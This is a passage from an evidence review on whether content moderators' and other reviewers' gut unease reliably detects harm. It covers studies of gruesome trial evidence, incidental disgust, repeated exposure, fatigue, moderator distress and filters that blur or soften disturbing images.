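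Wan and colleagues then compared the two kinds of information directly, using 63,285 intensive-care admissions in the United States to predict, 12 hours ahead, which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest. A standard score based mainly on vital signs caught 24% of these patients, and 12% of its alarms were right. A model that used only the frequency of nurses' observations caught 23%, and 19% of its alarms were right. A model that used both caught 28%, and 26% of its alarms were right, which means about three false alarms for each correct one, compared with seven for the standard score. Some of that improvement may be because the researchers fitted the combined model to the data but used the standard score with a fixed cut-off.

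### Gruesome photographs and guilty verdicts

Jurors who look at photographs of a murder victim are in a position more like a moderator's. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) gave 102 Australian students an account of a murder trial and asked them for a verdict. Only some of the students read a detailed description of the wounds, and each student saw gruesome photographs, neutral ones or none.

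*Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) reports that students who saw gruesome photographs were more likely to convict than students who saw none, and that their greater anger at the defendant helped to explain the verdicts. A gruesome description had no effect on students' emotions or verdicts. Because the comparison group saw no pictures, it is unclear how much of the photographs' effect came from the gore and how much from seeing any picture at all.

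Jessica Salerno, a psychologist at Arizona State University, dealt with that problem in *Seeing red* (2017) by showing mock jurors the same gruesome photographs in either colour or black and white. She ran two online experiments, with 193 and 354 participants. Those who saw the colour versions were 2.5 times as likely to convict as those who saw no gruesome photographs, according to ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017). The black-and-white versions made no difference. Disgust, not anger, accounted for the effect of colour.

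This looks like a lower threshold, and the second experiment found a more serious problem, which was poorer discrimination. Salerno also varied the strength of the defence evidence, and jurors who had seen the colour photographs were less sensitive to whether it was strong or weak. The effect was greatest in people who were more aware of their bodily sensations, which weakens the case for advising reviewers to listen to their gut.

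The evidence in the wider literature is weaker than in these two experiments. Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine studies of whether emotion explains the effect of gruesome evidence on verdicts. Six tested disgust, and three of those found that it explained the effect. The reviewers give more weight to those three, which include both of Salerno's, mainly because of their samples. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis in which gruesome photographs had only a small effect on verdicts compared with neutral ones. All nine studies used mock jurors, whose verdicts have no real consequences, so real jurors might react more strongly. But real jurors also deliberate together, which might correct some of the bias.

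How far this applies to reviewers depends on what they have to decide. A juror in a murder trial usually has to decide whether the defendant did it, and the amount of blood in a photograph has no bearing on that. Her disgust is irrelevant to the question even though the photograph caused it. In The Jury Expert, Salerno and a co-author distinguish emotional evidence that gives jurors unique information about the harm from evidence that merely upsets them. Blood in a video can be informative for a moderator, who has to decide whether an injury is real. An officer who must decide whether the man in a video is a fighter is more like the juror. Footage of what fighters did last week doesn't help her identify him, and it may make her angry. Bandes and Salerno (2015) warn that angry jurors may stop being open to evidence on the other side.

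### Disgust from an unrelated source

Other psychologists have tested whether disgust makes people judge more harshly even when it comes from something irrelevant. In a typical experiment, people smell something foul or drink something bitter and then say how wrong various acts are. The smell or taste contains no information about the acts, so if these people condemn them more severely than a comparison group, disgust has lowered their threshold for condemnation.

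Early experiments often found that people made harsher moral judgments when they felt disgust unrelated to what they were judging. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies, including unpublished ones, and found a small average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect vanished (d = -0.01). They regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper bound because many of the experiments had other flaws.

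Later work hasn't restored confidence in the original finding. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* lists papers that question whether these effects replicate, whether they are specific to disgust and whether they exist at all.

Defenders have raised some reasonable objections to individual replications. In a related experiment, people who had been thinking about cleanliness judged wrongdoing more leniently. In the failed replication, 41% of answers were at the top of the scale, compared with 28% in the original, which left less room for any effect to appear, according to *Confounds in “Failed” Replications*. That may explain one failure, but it doesn't explain why the average across 50 studies falls to zero. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) still describes the debate as unresolved.

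Disgust may not be the most important feeling here. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The ice-water group judged most harshly, especially for moderate offences. If the result holds up, ordinary physical discomfort can make people stricter about borderline cases, where a reviewer's judgement matters most. But similar experiments have held up badly, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

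If irrelevant disgust has almost no effect on judgment, horror left over from one clip may distort a moderator's next verdict less than one would fear. But a bad smell in a laboratory is much weaker than a shift spent watching real violence, so the experiments can't show whether this holds for moderators.

The link between disgust and condemnation is clearer when researchers compare different people. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data on 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted tend to judge acts more harshly (r = 0.23, a modest correlation). But *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* presents evidence that people who are sensitive to many other feelings are morally harsher too, and that easily disgusted people also judge non-moral things more extremely. That looks like a general difference in how readily people make strong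 judgements. Whether a post stays online may then depend partly on which reviewer gets it, and these correlations are not evidence that the more sensitive reviewer is right more often.

### Feedback and experience

Practice and feedback may explain why a nurse's worry is informative when a juror's disgust is not. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that nurses observe many patients closely and soon find out what happened to them, and that people learn to recognise patterns under these conditions. A juror may sit through one murder trial in a lifetime and never learn for certain whether the verdict was correct.

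Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to make gut feelings more accurate. Nurses with more than a year in the job were right about 79% of the deteriorations they identified, compared with 68% for newer nurses. But Van den Bruel and colleagues found that the gut feelings of experienced doctors were no more accurate than those of their juniors. Turnbull and colleagues found that experienced clinicians had gut feelings more often, but stress that this didn't make them more accurate. They argue that the quality of feedback matters as well as the amount.

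In the Riga study, specialists had a lower false-alarm rate than trainees (8% against 26%), but also a lower hit rate (39% against 61%). The difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate was about the same in both groups, at 31 points for specialists and 35 for trainees. Much of the specialists' lower false-alarm rate could therefore be due to a higher threshold for raising an alarm rather than to expertise.

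None of these researchers varied the feedback people received, so its importance is still a hypothesis, though a plausible one. If it is correct, the kind of feedback matters a great deal. If Dana's employer audits her by checking her verdicts against the rulebook, her unease may gradually come to match the rules and no longer help her notice what they miss. She would learn more from hearing that the boy in the stairwell had gone to hospital, or that the wrestlers were friends who had successfully appealed.

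Even that would only train her to judge facts. A blood test can show that a doctor was right to worry, but no later event can show in the same way that a rule is unjust or that a lawful strike was wrong. The medical evidence therefore gives some reason to trust her unease about whether a beating is real, but much less reason to trust her unease about whether correctly applying the policy is morally acceptable.

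### Adding a reviewer to a machine

An invented example shows how useful a modest signal is when a machine already catches most harmful items. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 items are harmful. The machine catches 950 of these, misses 50 and, for simplicity, leaves up all 99,000 harmless items. Reviewers then look at everything left up, and feel uneasy about 30% of the missed items and 2% of the harmless ones. These rates are close to the Belgian doctors' rates for children whose examination had been reassuring.

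The reviewers catch 15 harmful items (30% of 50) and raise 1,980 false alarms (2% of 99,000), so one alarm in 133 is right. In the earlier example, 24% of Dana's alarms were right, even though her unease was a weaker signal. She was six times as likely to feel uneasy at a mistake as at a harmless clip, while these reviewers are 15 times as likely. Her alarms were right more often because her software was wrong about one clip in 20, while this machine is wrong about roughly one item in 2,000. As machines improve, reviewers with the same skill will raise more false alarms for every mistake they catch.

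Checking all the alarms would take about 33 hours at a minute each. The first look takes much longer. At 20 seconds per item, reviewers need about 550 hours to get through the 99,050 items that the machine left up, or nearly 37 hours for each harmful item they catch. That would be far too long for mild insults, but it could be well worth it if each harmful item were a planned strike on a family home.

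The calculation also depends on whether people and the machine miss the same items. Suppose an employer tests the reviewers on all 1,000 harmful items and finds that they feel uneasy about 300 of them. That figure is compatible with very different results:

| | Uneasy at the 950 the machine catches | Uneasy at the 50 it misses | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same blind spots | 300 | 0 | 30% |
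| Unrelated misses | 285 | 15 | 30% |
| Opposite strengths | 250 | 50 | 30% |

The reviewers raise 1,980 false alarms in every case, but the share of the machine's misses that they catch ranges from none in the first case to all in the last.

The medical studies suggest that some overlap between gut feelings and recognised warning signs is normal. The Belgian doctors' hit rate was 62% overall but 33% among children whose examination had been reassuring, and in Riga nearly all the correct gut feelings were about children who also had a recognised warning sign. People and machines that rely on the same cues will tend to miss the same cases. If both respond to blood and screaming, both will miss the stairwell clip, where everyone is laughing. A machine that learned from past moderators' verdicts may also miss what they missed. Wan and colleagues got better results by combining nurses' judgement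 with a vital-signs score, because nurses notice things the score leaves out.

An employer who wants to know what reviewers add should therefore test them on items the machine got wrong. Such items are hard to find, because a random sample of 2,000 items the machine left up would contain about one mistake. User reports and successful appeals will identify more mistakes at less expense, but only where somebody has already noticed the harm.

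## What do repeated exposure and fatigue do to the signal?

A mock juror gives one verdict, whereas a moderator may make more than a thousand decisions in a shift and return the next day. Even if her unease is accurate in her first week, the claim also requires it to stay accurate as the work becomes routine. Repetition might dull her feelings, and long hours might tire her. These are separate problems, since a night's sleep could relieve her tiredness without restoring her feelings.

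### The moral-repetition effect

People judge wrongdoing a little less harshly when they have read about it before, which psychologists call the moral-repetition effect. The usual explanation is that people judge how bad an act is partly by how angry it makes them, and reading about the same act again makes them less angry than it did the first time.

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants. The effect appeared for business misconduct, sharing fake news and various everyday misdeeds, and participants also thought that acts they had already read about deserved less punishment. The effect disappeared when Effron told people to base their judgements on reason rather than emotion, which is good evidence that feelings cause it.

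In these experiments, only minutes separated one reading from the next. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, used a setting closer to ordinary life. For 15 days they texted 607 American adults five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby, and paid them to reply with how interesting each one was. Some headlines were repeated, and by the end participants had seen them 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical the behaviour was, from 0 to 100, in eight of the repeated headlines and eight new ones.

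Participants gave the acts in repeated headlines an average wrongness rating of 79.40, compared with 80.85 for those in new headlines. Pillai and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition at 1.43 points, about half the three points found in comparable laboratory experiments. Participants were also about two points less angry about the repeated headlines, which accounted statistically for 0.97 of the 1.43 points. However, they rated their anger and the wrongness of the act in the same survey, so a milder moral judgement may have lowered the anger rating, rather than the reverse.

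Each additional viewing had less effect than the one before. The fitted curve implies a loss of about 0.55 points each time the number of viewings doubles, or 2.2 points after 16 viewings. If the curve held up to 1,000 viewings, which nobody has tested, the total loss would be only 5.5 points.

Repeated exposure does seem to weaken moral condemnation. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) replicated an earlier finding about fake news with a larger set of false headlines. But the effect is small, and no one came to see slapping a baby as acceptable. A shift of 1.43 points changes a verdict only when the item was already that close to the threshold, but those borderline items are where unease is supposed to help.

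Participants also found repeated headlines slightly more believable than new ones (51 against 47 out of 100), although all the headlines were false. A moderator who sees the same hoax all week may be less angry about it and also less sure that it is a hoax.

### From repeated headlines to a varied queue

These participants read the same sentence up to 16 times, whereas Dana sees hundreds of different clips. The beating in the stairwell is new to her even if she has watched many other beatings. If people grow numb only to a particular item, her reaction should weaken mainly to viral videos that keep turning up. But if they grow numb to a whole type of wrongdoing, every beating she watches will weaken her reaction to the next.

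Repetition lowers ratings even when the source of the news changes. In two experiments in the supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, it lowered them by 1.87 points when each report came from a different news outlet, and by 3.09 when different social media users shared the same headline. Varying the source makes the task a bit more like a moderator's queue, but the company in the headline had still done the same thing each time.

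In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) also found an opposite effect. People who hear about a wrong from many sources infer that it is notorious, which makes it seem worse. In one experiment, Brady and Effron told participants that each repeated wrongdoing had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings, but it no longer made them more lenient. So people can condemn an act as strongly as before while their feelings about it fade, if they have another reason to condemn it. A moderator who can see that thousands of users have reported a post might have such a reason.

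The evidence from police work covers varied material but comes only from interviews. In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, an investigator recalled feeling physically sick at first and "almost nothing really" after a few weeks, adding, "I would happily eat sandwiches while doing it." Staff seemed to become numb to every type of distressing image they encountered, and reacted strongly again only when they saw something new. Two were uneasy about the change and wondered how it was affecting their sense of right and wrong.

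If reactions do return for new material, the claim is stronger than the sandwiches suggest. Written rules are weakest on material nobody has seen before, and a numbed reviewer might still react to it. She would be worse at noticing a wrong that looks familiar. By her eighth month Dana has seen thousands of prank videos, and the stairwell clip looks like any other.

### Moderators' distress

Many moderators are distressed, which suggests that they don't simply go numb. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found that 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress and 34% had scores associated with clinical depression.

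Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who rarely saw it. This is often called a dose-response effect, but distress seems to jump at daily exposure rather than rise steadily with frequency.

Other results seem to contradict this. *I've Seen Enough* reports a survey of 166 moderators who worked for international contractors. Based on questionnaires, 26% had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 49% had probable depression, but the number of hours a day they spent on distressing content did not predict how severe either was.

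Two explanations could reconcile the surveys. All 166 moderators had jobs that involved distressing material, averaging three hours of it a day, whereas Spence and DeMarco could compare daily viewers with people who rarely saw any. Perhaps daily exposure does harm but a fourth hour adds little. The analysis of hours also controlled for how badly intrusive memories of their work troubled the moderators. Exposure presumably does some of its harm by causing such memories, so this adjustment could hide part of its effect.

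The questionnaires may also overestimate how many moderators are ill. In the smaller American sample, five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but clinical interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The interviewers still found more severe symptoms among the moderators than among technology workers who didn't review such material.

*Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that few researchers have followed moderators over time. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators who were offered resilience training at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Their average secondary traumatic stress score hardly changed, from 21.1 in the first three months to 21.2 after about a year, on a scale from 10 to 50. Their burnout rose slightly, and their satisfaction from helping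 people fell slightly.

That is more encouraging than the surveys, but the researchers work for TaskUs and had no comparison group. The company also screens applicants for psychological traits that might put them at risk. Only 131 of the 311 participants provided data at the last stage, and the researchers don't know how many of the others had quit. If the moderators who coped worst were more likely to leave, the rest would look healthier than moderators in general.

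None of these figures measures unease. Dana could have nightmares about last month's clips and feel nothing about the one in front of her. An employer has good reason to reduce distress whether or not moderators' feelings help them find mistakes, and can't take high distress as a sign that those feelings are helping.

### Numbing and heightened sensitivity

Park and colleagues point out that exposure can make moderators more responsive to stressful material instead of numbing them, though they measured neither effect in their experiment.

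In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) report results that seem to support heightened sensitivity. They had 387 people, nearly all with moderation experience, sort through 400 social media posts, many of them racist, sexist or threatening. Participants got a 30-second break every 20 posts. Some saw only the words "Take a break!", and others also saw a picture of a baby animal or a beautiful landscape. Cook and colleagues expected the pictures to help.

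Participants who had moderated for more than two years reported more stress, fatigue and emotional distress afterwards than those with less experience. The differences were modest (for distress, 1.85 versus 1.63 on a five-point scale). Pictures of kittens or mountains made no clear difference to newer moderators, but experienced moderators were more tired and distressed if they had seen the pictures than if they had seen only the words.

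Cook and colleagues suggest that long-serving moderators suffer from compassion fatigue, an exhaustion that builds up in people who care for others, and that a picture of a vulnerable animal reminds them of everyone they are trying to protect. They acknowledge that they didn't measure this, so it is speculation. They also measured distress only after the task, so the experienced moderators may already have been more distressed before they read any posts. Because of a survey setup error, participants chose one of three links instead of being randomly assigned to a type of break.

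Long service may make moderators more sensitive, but they will be no better at detecting wrongs if crude jokes also upset them more.

Whether a moderator becomes numb may depend partly on her own efforts. *Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* describes how familiarity with distressing posts can make moderators more resilient if they are in a good frame of mind, but can desensitise them if they don't guard against it. Pendse and colleagues describe moderators who try to keep an emotional distance from content at work and to strengthen their protective reactions in everyday life. This is a sensible way to stay healthy, but if it works, a moderator will not be moved by a fight in the queue she is paid to judge, even though she would be moved by one in the street.

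### The decline of attention

A reviewer whose feelings are intact can still miss things because she is no longer paying attention. In the 1940s, the psychologist N. Mackworth had people watch or listen for brief, occasional signals over long periods. They detected fewer signals as time went on, and the decline was robust after the first half hour (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause is still disputed.

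A fall in detections could mean that people have become worse at telling signals from everything else, that they have become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or that they have stopped looking for part of the time. Suppose Dana catches 30 of 50 beatings when she is fresh and 20 when she is tired. Her false alarms would show which of these had happened:

| | Beatings flagged (of 50) | Harmless clips flagged (of 950) | Share of alarms that are right |
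|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Tired: worse at telling them apart | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Tired: more reluctant to flag | 20 | 35 | 36% |
| Tired: ignores a third of the clips | 20 | 63 | 24% |

(The figure of 35 assumes that the strength of her unease follows a bell curve of the same width for beatings and harmless clips.)

The remedy depends on the cause. If Dana has only become more reluctant to flag clips, her employer could ask her to flag fainter doubts. She would then catch the beatings she now misses, though the false alarms would return too. That wouldn't work if she can no longer tell the clips apart, and it certainly wouldn't work if she isn't watching them. The remedy for dulled feelings also depends on what has changed. If repetition weakens her reactions to all clips equally, a lower threshold for flagging would make up for it. Pillai and colleagues couldn't test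 whether the effect is equal because all their headlines described wrongdoing, which left no harmless items that could produce false alarms.

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether the decline comes from reluctance or a real loss of ability. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites researchers who attribute much of it to reluctance. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that the usual laboratory tasks produce too few false alarms to distinguish the two.

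It is also unclear how well these experiments represent review work. Waiting for a faint flash is dull, whereas moderators have to decide about every item, and many items are far from dull. Review work is more like the experiments when a machine has already removed most of the harmful material and real problems are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people looked at a row of six discs every two seconds and reported when one disc was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows had a larger disc, and people detected a smaller share of these rows when they were rarer. If reviewers behave the same way, a better filter will leave fewer mistakes for them to find, and they will miss a larger share of those mistakes.

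### Judges before and after breaks

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the most famous study of tired decision-makers, analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Judges worked in three sessions a day, separated by a snack and a lunch. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, then about 65% again after a break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that judges became mentally depleted and chose the easier option of refusing.

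This would be alarming if true, because a prisoner's freedom would depend on his place in the queue. But Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they accounted for legal representation.

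Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, raised a subtler objection. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for refusals. Glöckner simulated a judge who is never tired or biased but won't start a case that would run past the start of a break. With five minutes left, she could fit in 46% of the cases she would refuse and 12% of those she would grant. A judge who grants 36% of requests overall would therefore grant only about 13% of the cases short enough to hear in those five minutes. The simulated share of requests granted fell steeply over a session, much as the real share did.

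The simulated judge must be able to guess which cases will be long. Danziger and colleagues say that the boards didn't know the details of upcoming cases, but Glöckner thinks the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer might be enough to go on. When he assumed no foresight, the way Danziger and colleagues had trimmed their data still produced a drop, but only of roughly 15%. So he shows that the effect of fatigue is probably much smaller than the famous graph suggests, but not that it is zero.

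Evidence from other professions is mixed. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes many studies that link poorer decisions to long hours, heavy workloads and a lack of breaks. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* criticises most earlier research for analysing existing records without stating predictions in advance. That matters because it is rarely obvious how fatigue should change people's decisions, so researchers can attribute opposite results to it. If tired doctors order more tests, fatigue may have stopped them thinking carefully about which are necessary, and if they order fewer, it may have stopped them bothering.

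### Can fatigue detect an error?

Tiredness builds up regardless of what the clips contain, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate would be equal. Dana might notice that she is exhausted and recheck her last fifty verdicts. That would be wise, but seeing how long she had been working could have prompted her to do the same.

A whole team's exhaustion can reveal a badly run process, but the employer could have learned that from the number of items reviewed and the hours worked, without exhausting anyone.

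If tired people do fall back on the easiest option, fatigue may lead Dana to accept the software's suggestion to leave the clip up. She would then stop correcting the software when it is wrong, but her verdicts would still look normal to anyone who measured how often she agreed with it.

### Does rest or rotation restore the reaction?

Rest helps with attention, at least in the laboratory. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in attention, while urging people to concentrate had no effect. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

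There is no comparable evidence that rest restores moral feeling. Pillai and colleagues still found the repetition effect a day or more after participants had last read a headline. They note that people may regain some of their reaction over time or in a new setting, but they didn't test how long a rest is needed. Cook and colleagues gave everyone breaks, so their results can't show whether breaks help.

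Rotating reviewers to a different kind of material looks more promising, because the police staff still reacted strongly to things they hadn't seen before. But nobody in those interviews tested rotation, and if it works by making people feel sick again, it will restore some of the distress along with the signal.

This evidence weakens the third of the five conditions, that unease stays reliable during routine work. It doesn't refute that condition, because none of these researchers tracked reviewers' hit rates and false-alarm rates over months on the job. The fifth condition, that nothing replaces the lost signal, also looks a little weaker, because Effron's participants judged repeated wrongs as severely as new ones after he told them to rely on reason. Dana could try the same thing by asking herself whether the boy in the stairwell agreed to be shoved, but she would need to notice him first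 and have time to ask.

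## Does softening the material change reviewers' verdicts?

Shielding leaves the decision to a person, so it removes a moral signal only if people decide or object differently when they see softened material. That could happen in two ways. Blurring the stairwell clip might hide the fourth boy's face, so Dana lacks a fact she needs, or she might still make out his face but feel less about it. The claim about unease concerns only the second, but either could make her less accurate.

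Most researchers have looked only at whether reviewers who see softened material still judge it correctly. For example, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, asked how little of an image a reviewer can see and still correctly identify it as objectionable.

### How much can reviewers still see?

Blurring makes reviewers less accurate when they can't undo it. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, each sorted nine images into sexual, graphic, safe or other. Accuracy was 12 percentage points lower with a medium blur than with the original images, and 27 points lower with a strong blur. But workers who could clear small areas of a strong blur by moving the mouse over them were as accurate as those who saw the originals, and about as fast.

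This is encouraging for adjustable blur, but Das and colleagues had removed any image that was hard to categorise. Their workers could also unblur whatever they needed to see. If Dana moves the mouse over the boy's face, she sees it as clearly as she would have without the blur.

Some filters hide gore but keep the outlines. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, showed softened pictures to 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. When a filter turned a photograph into a black-and-white drawing, 104 of them could describe the scene, but only seven could when the researchers blurred a whole photograph. One person who saw the drawing inferred from a pair of flip-flops that the people standing by a dead man weren't soldiers.

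Other filters hide too much detail. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (2024), Lee, Seo and colleagues asked crowd workers about the weather, location and number of cars in ten videos of car crashes. Workers who saw the original videos got 22.4 of the 30 answers right on average, compared with 13.2 for those who saw a cartoon version. In *Reducing Affective Responses to Surgical Images and Videos Through Stylization*, Besançon, Semmo and colleagues had surgeons try out filters. The surgeons found colour changes and many artistic styles unusable, but approved of a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps edges sharp.

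Moderators seem to review images about as well in greyscale as in colour. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports a trial on a live review queue at Google. Moderators worked for two weeks with ordinary images and then for two weeks with greyscale ones, which they could switch back to colour. According to a summary by Park and colleagues, greyscale didn't harm their performance. Das and colleagues add that the moderators were still good at flagging the most violent images.

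Softened text raises a different problem, because the offensive words may be what breaks the rule. Park and colleagues tested HateBuffer, the tool that covers the target of a hateful comment and rewrites the insults, on 80 Korean speakers, 11 of whom had moderated before. Everyone judged the same 100 comments, half of them hateful, in one of four versions:

| What participants saw | Severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Accuracy | Hit rate (recall) | False-alarm rate |
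|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 3.94 | 79% | 62% | 4% |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 75% | 54% | 4% |
| Insults paraphrased | 3.66 | 80% | 67% | 7% |
| Both, with the originals a click away | 3.58 | 79% | 71% | 13% |

(The false-alarm rates follow from the accuracy and hit rates, so rounding could put them a point or two out.)

Only the differences in severity between the first group and the others have statistical support. The differences in accuracy and hit rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 and p = 0.17), although Park and colleagues mention "a slight increase in recall" in their summary. But with 20 people in each group, the experiment couldn't rule out large effects. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of hiding the target on the hit rate runs from a 27-point loss to an 11-point gain.

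Even if the last group's higher hit rate is real, the group also had about three times as many false alarms. That looks more like a lower threshold for deleting comments than a better ability to recognize hate. One participant who saw paraphrased insults said she had often imagined the worst case and deleted the comment.

The interviews give clearer evidence that the tool hid something important. When participants looked back over their decisions, some who had seen comments with the target hidden or the text paraphrased wanted to delete ones they had kept, often because the tool had covered or replaced a slur. Hiding the target also hides the offence when the commenter's name for a group is itself the insult.

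### Does softening make the work less upsetting?

Google's moderators felt more positive during the two weeks they viewed images in greyscale, but their negative feelings didn't change. Blurring made them feel less positive, and they found it frustrating. All the moderators saw ordinary images first and could tell what had changed, so some of the benefit of greyscale may have come from their expecting it to help.

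Das and colleagues also found that blurring improved some feelings more than others. Forty per cent of the workers who saw the original images said that doing this work full-time would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 18% of those who could uncover parts of a blurred image with the mouse. Workers who could adjust the blur with a slider reported more positive feelings than those who saw the originals. Neither design reduced negative feelings. The answers about exhaustion were predictions by people who had looked at nine pictures.

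HateBuffer didn't improve mood or reduce fatigue. All four groups felt worse and more tired after the task, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would explain. Paraphrasing made each comment milder, but it may have defeated its purpose by making people spend longer reading. Participants who read paraphrased insults took about 26 minutes to get through the comments, compared with 18 minutes for those who read the originals.

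The most careful test is by Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. They randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images in original, greyscale or blurred form. Most of the images were disturbing, and some showed dead bodies or torture. Participants reported their mood and anxiety before and after. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited.

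Softening the images made no detectable difference to mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories. For negative mood, the results were about 20 times as likely if softening had no effect as if it had one, though that ratio depends on the effect size assumed beforehand.

In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, as Facebook's moderators can. Seventy per cent chose the originals, and about half of these said they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose softened images had no better mood, no less anxiety and no fewer intrusive memories than the others, and they found their intrusive memories more distressing. People who are easily upset may be more likely to choose softened images, so this doesn't mean that softening made things worse.

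People often think softening helps even when measurements show no benefit. Participants who chose softened images rated them as fairly helpful in reducing the impact, and three-quarters of those who rated HateBuffer's paraphrasing agreed that it had protected their wellbeing. Employers should be wary of relying on such reports. In UNI Global Union's survey, 81% of moderators said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. A company could respond in good faith by adding the filters that unions ask for, yet fail to reduce most of the distress.

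One possible explanation is that people imagine what they can't see. Participants who saw blurred images told Lewitzka and colleagues that they had worked hard to picture the details, and some of HateBuffer's users guessed the original insults. One participant in Sarridis and colleagues' study complained that some filters "make you imagine whatever you want". None of these researchers tested whether imagination kept the distress going. If it does, it could also cause false alarms, because a sleeping person may look dead when blurred.

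Stronger filters may reduce distress more. The drawing filter reduced negative feelings by 30% on average, from 2.16 to 1.50 on a five-point scale. However, each participant rated both the drawing and the original photograph, and could probably guess which was meant to be less upsetting. In the car-crash experiment, six of ten negative emotions rose among people who watched the original videos, and none rose significantly among those who watched cartoons. But Lee and colleagues tested each group separately for a rise instead of comparing the groups, so the evidence that cartoons helped is weaker than it sounds.

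| Experiment | Participants | Material softened | Feeling | Accuracy | Perceived severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karunakaran and Ramakrishan | Google moderators (76 for greyscale, 37 for blur) | Images in a live queue | Greyscale raised positive feeling and blur lowered it; no change in negative feeling | No reported loss with greyscale | No measure |
| Das and colleagues | Crowd workers | Images, with fixed or adjustable blur | Less exhaustion with mouse-over, more positive feeling with slider; no change in negative feeling | 12 to 27 points lower with fixed blur, about level with adjustable blur | No measure |
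| Sarridis and colleagues | 107 journalists, investigators and others | Photographs, with five filters | 18% to 38% less negative feeling | 97% could describe the drawing, 7% the full blur | No measure |
| Lee and colleagues | 280 crowd workers, 40 per group | Car-crash videos | No significant rise in negative emotions with cartoons | 13.2 of 30 with cartoons, 22.4 with originals | No measure |
| Park and colleagues | 80 Korean speakers | Hateful comments | No improvement in mood or fatigue | 75% to 80%, with no supported difference | Lower (3.56 to 3.66, against 3.94) |
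| Lewitzka and colleagues, first experiment | 309 online participants | Images, in a randomly assigned format | No benefit | At least 13.4 of 14 in every format | No measure |
| Lewitzka and colleagues, second experiment | 365 online participants | Images, in a format of their choice | No benefit; more distressing memories | At least 13.5 of 14 in every format | No measure |

### What unchanged accuracy can show

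The table shows that reviewers often judged softened material as accurately as the originals, but that doesn't mean they can do without their distress. To find out whether distress helps people judge, an experimenter has to reduce it and see whether verdicts get worse. Lewitzka and colleagues' participants were about as upset by blurred images as by the originals, so we would expect similar verdicts whether or not distress matters to good judgement.

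Their experiments also left little room for verdicts to differ. The researchers scored accuracy only on 14 images that at least 90% of earlier participants had agreed broke the rules, and they excluded anyone who got more than three of these wrong or objected to harmless images. They also included ten debatable images, such as one of a knife held to someone's neck with no visible injury, but had picked images on which people agreed to about the same extent in every format. These choices were sensible for a study of mood, and the researchers call their accuracy check exploratory, but the choices removed most of the cases in which a reviewer's unease could have affected the verdict.

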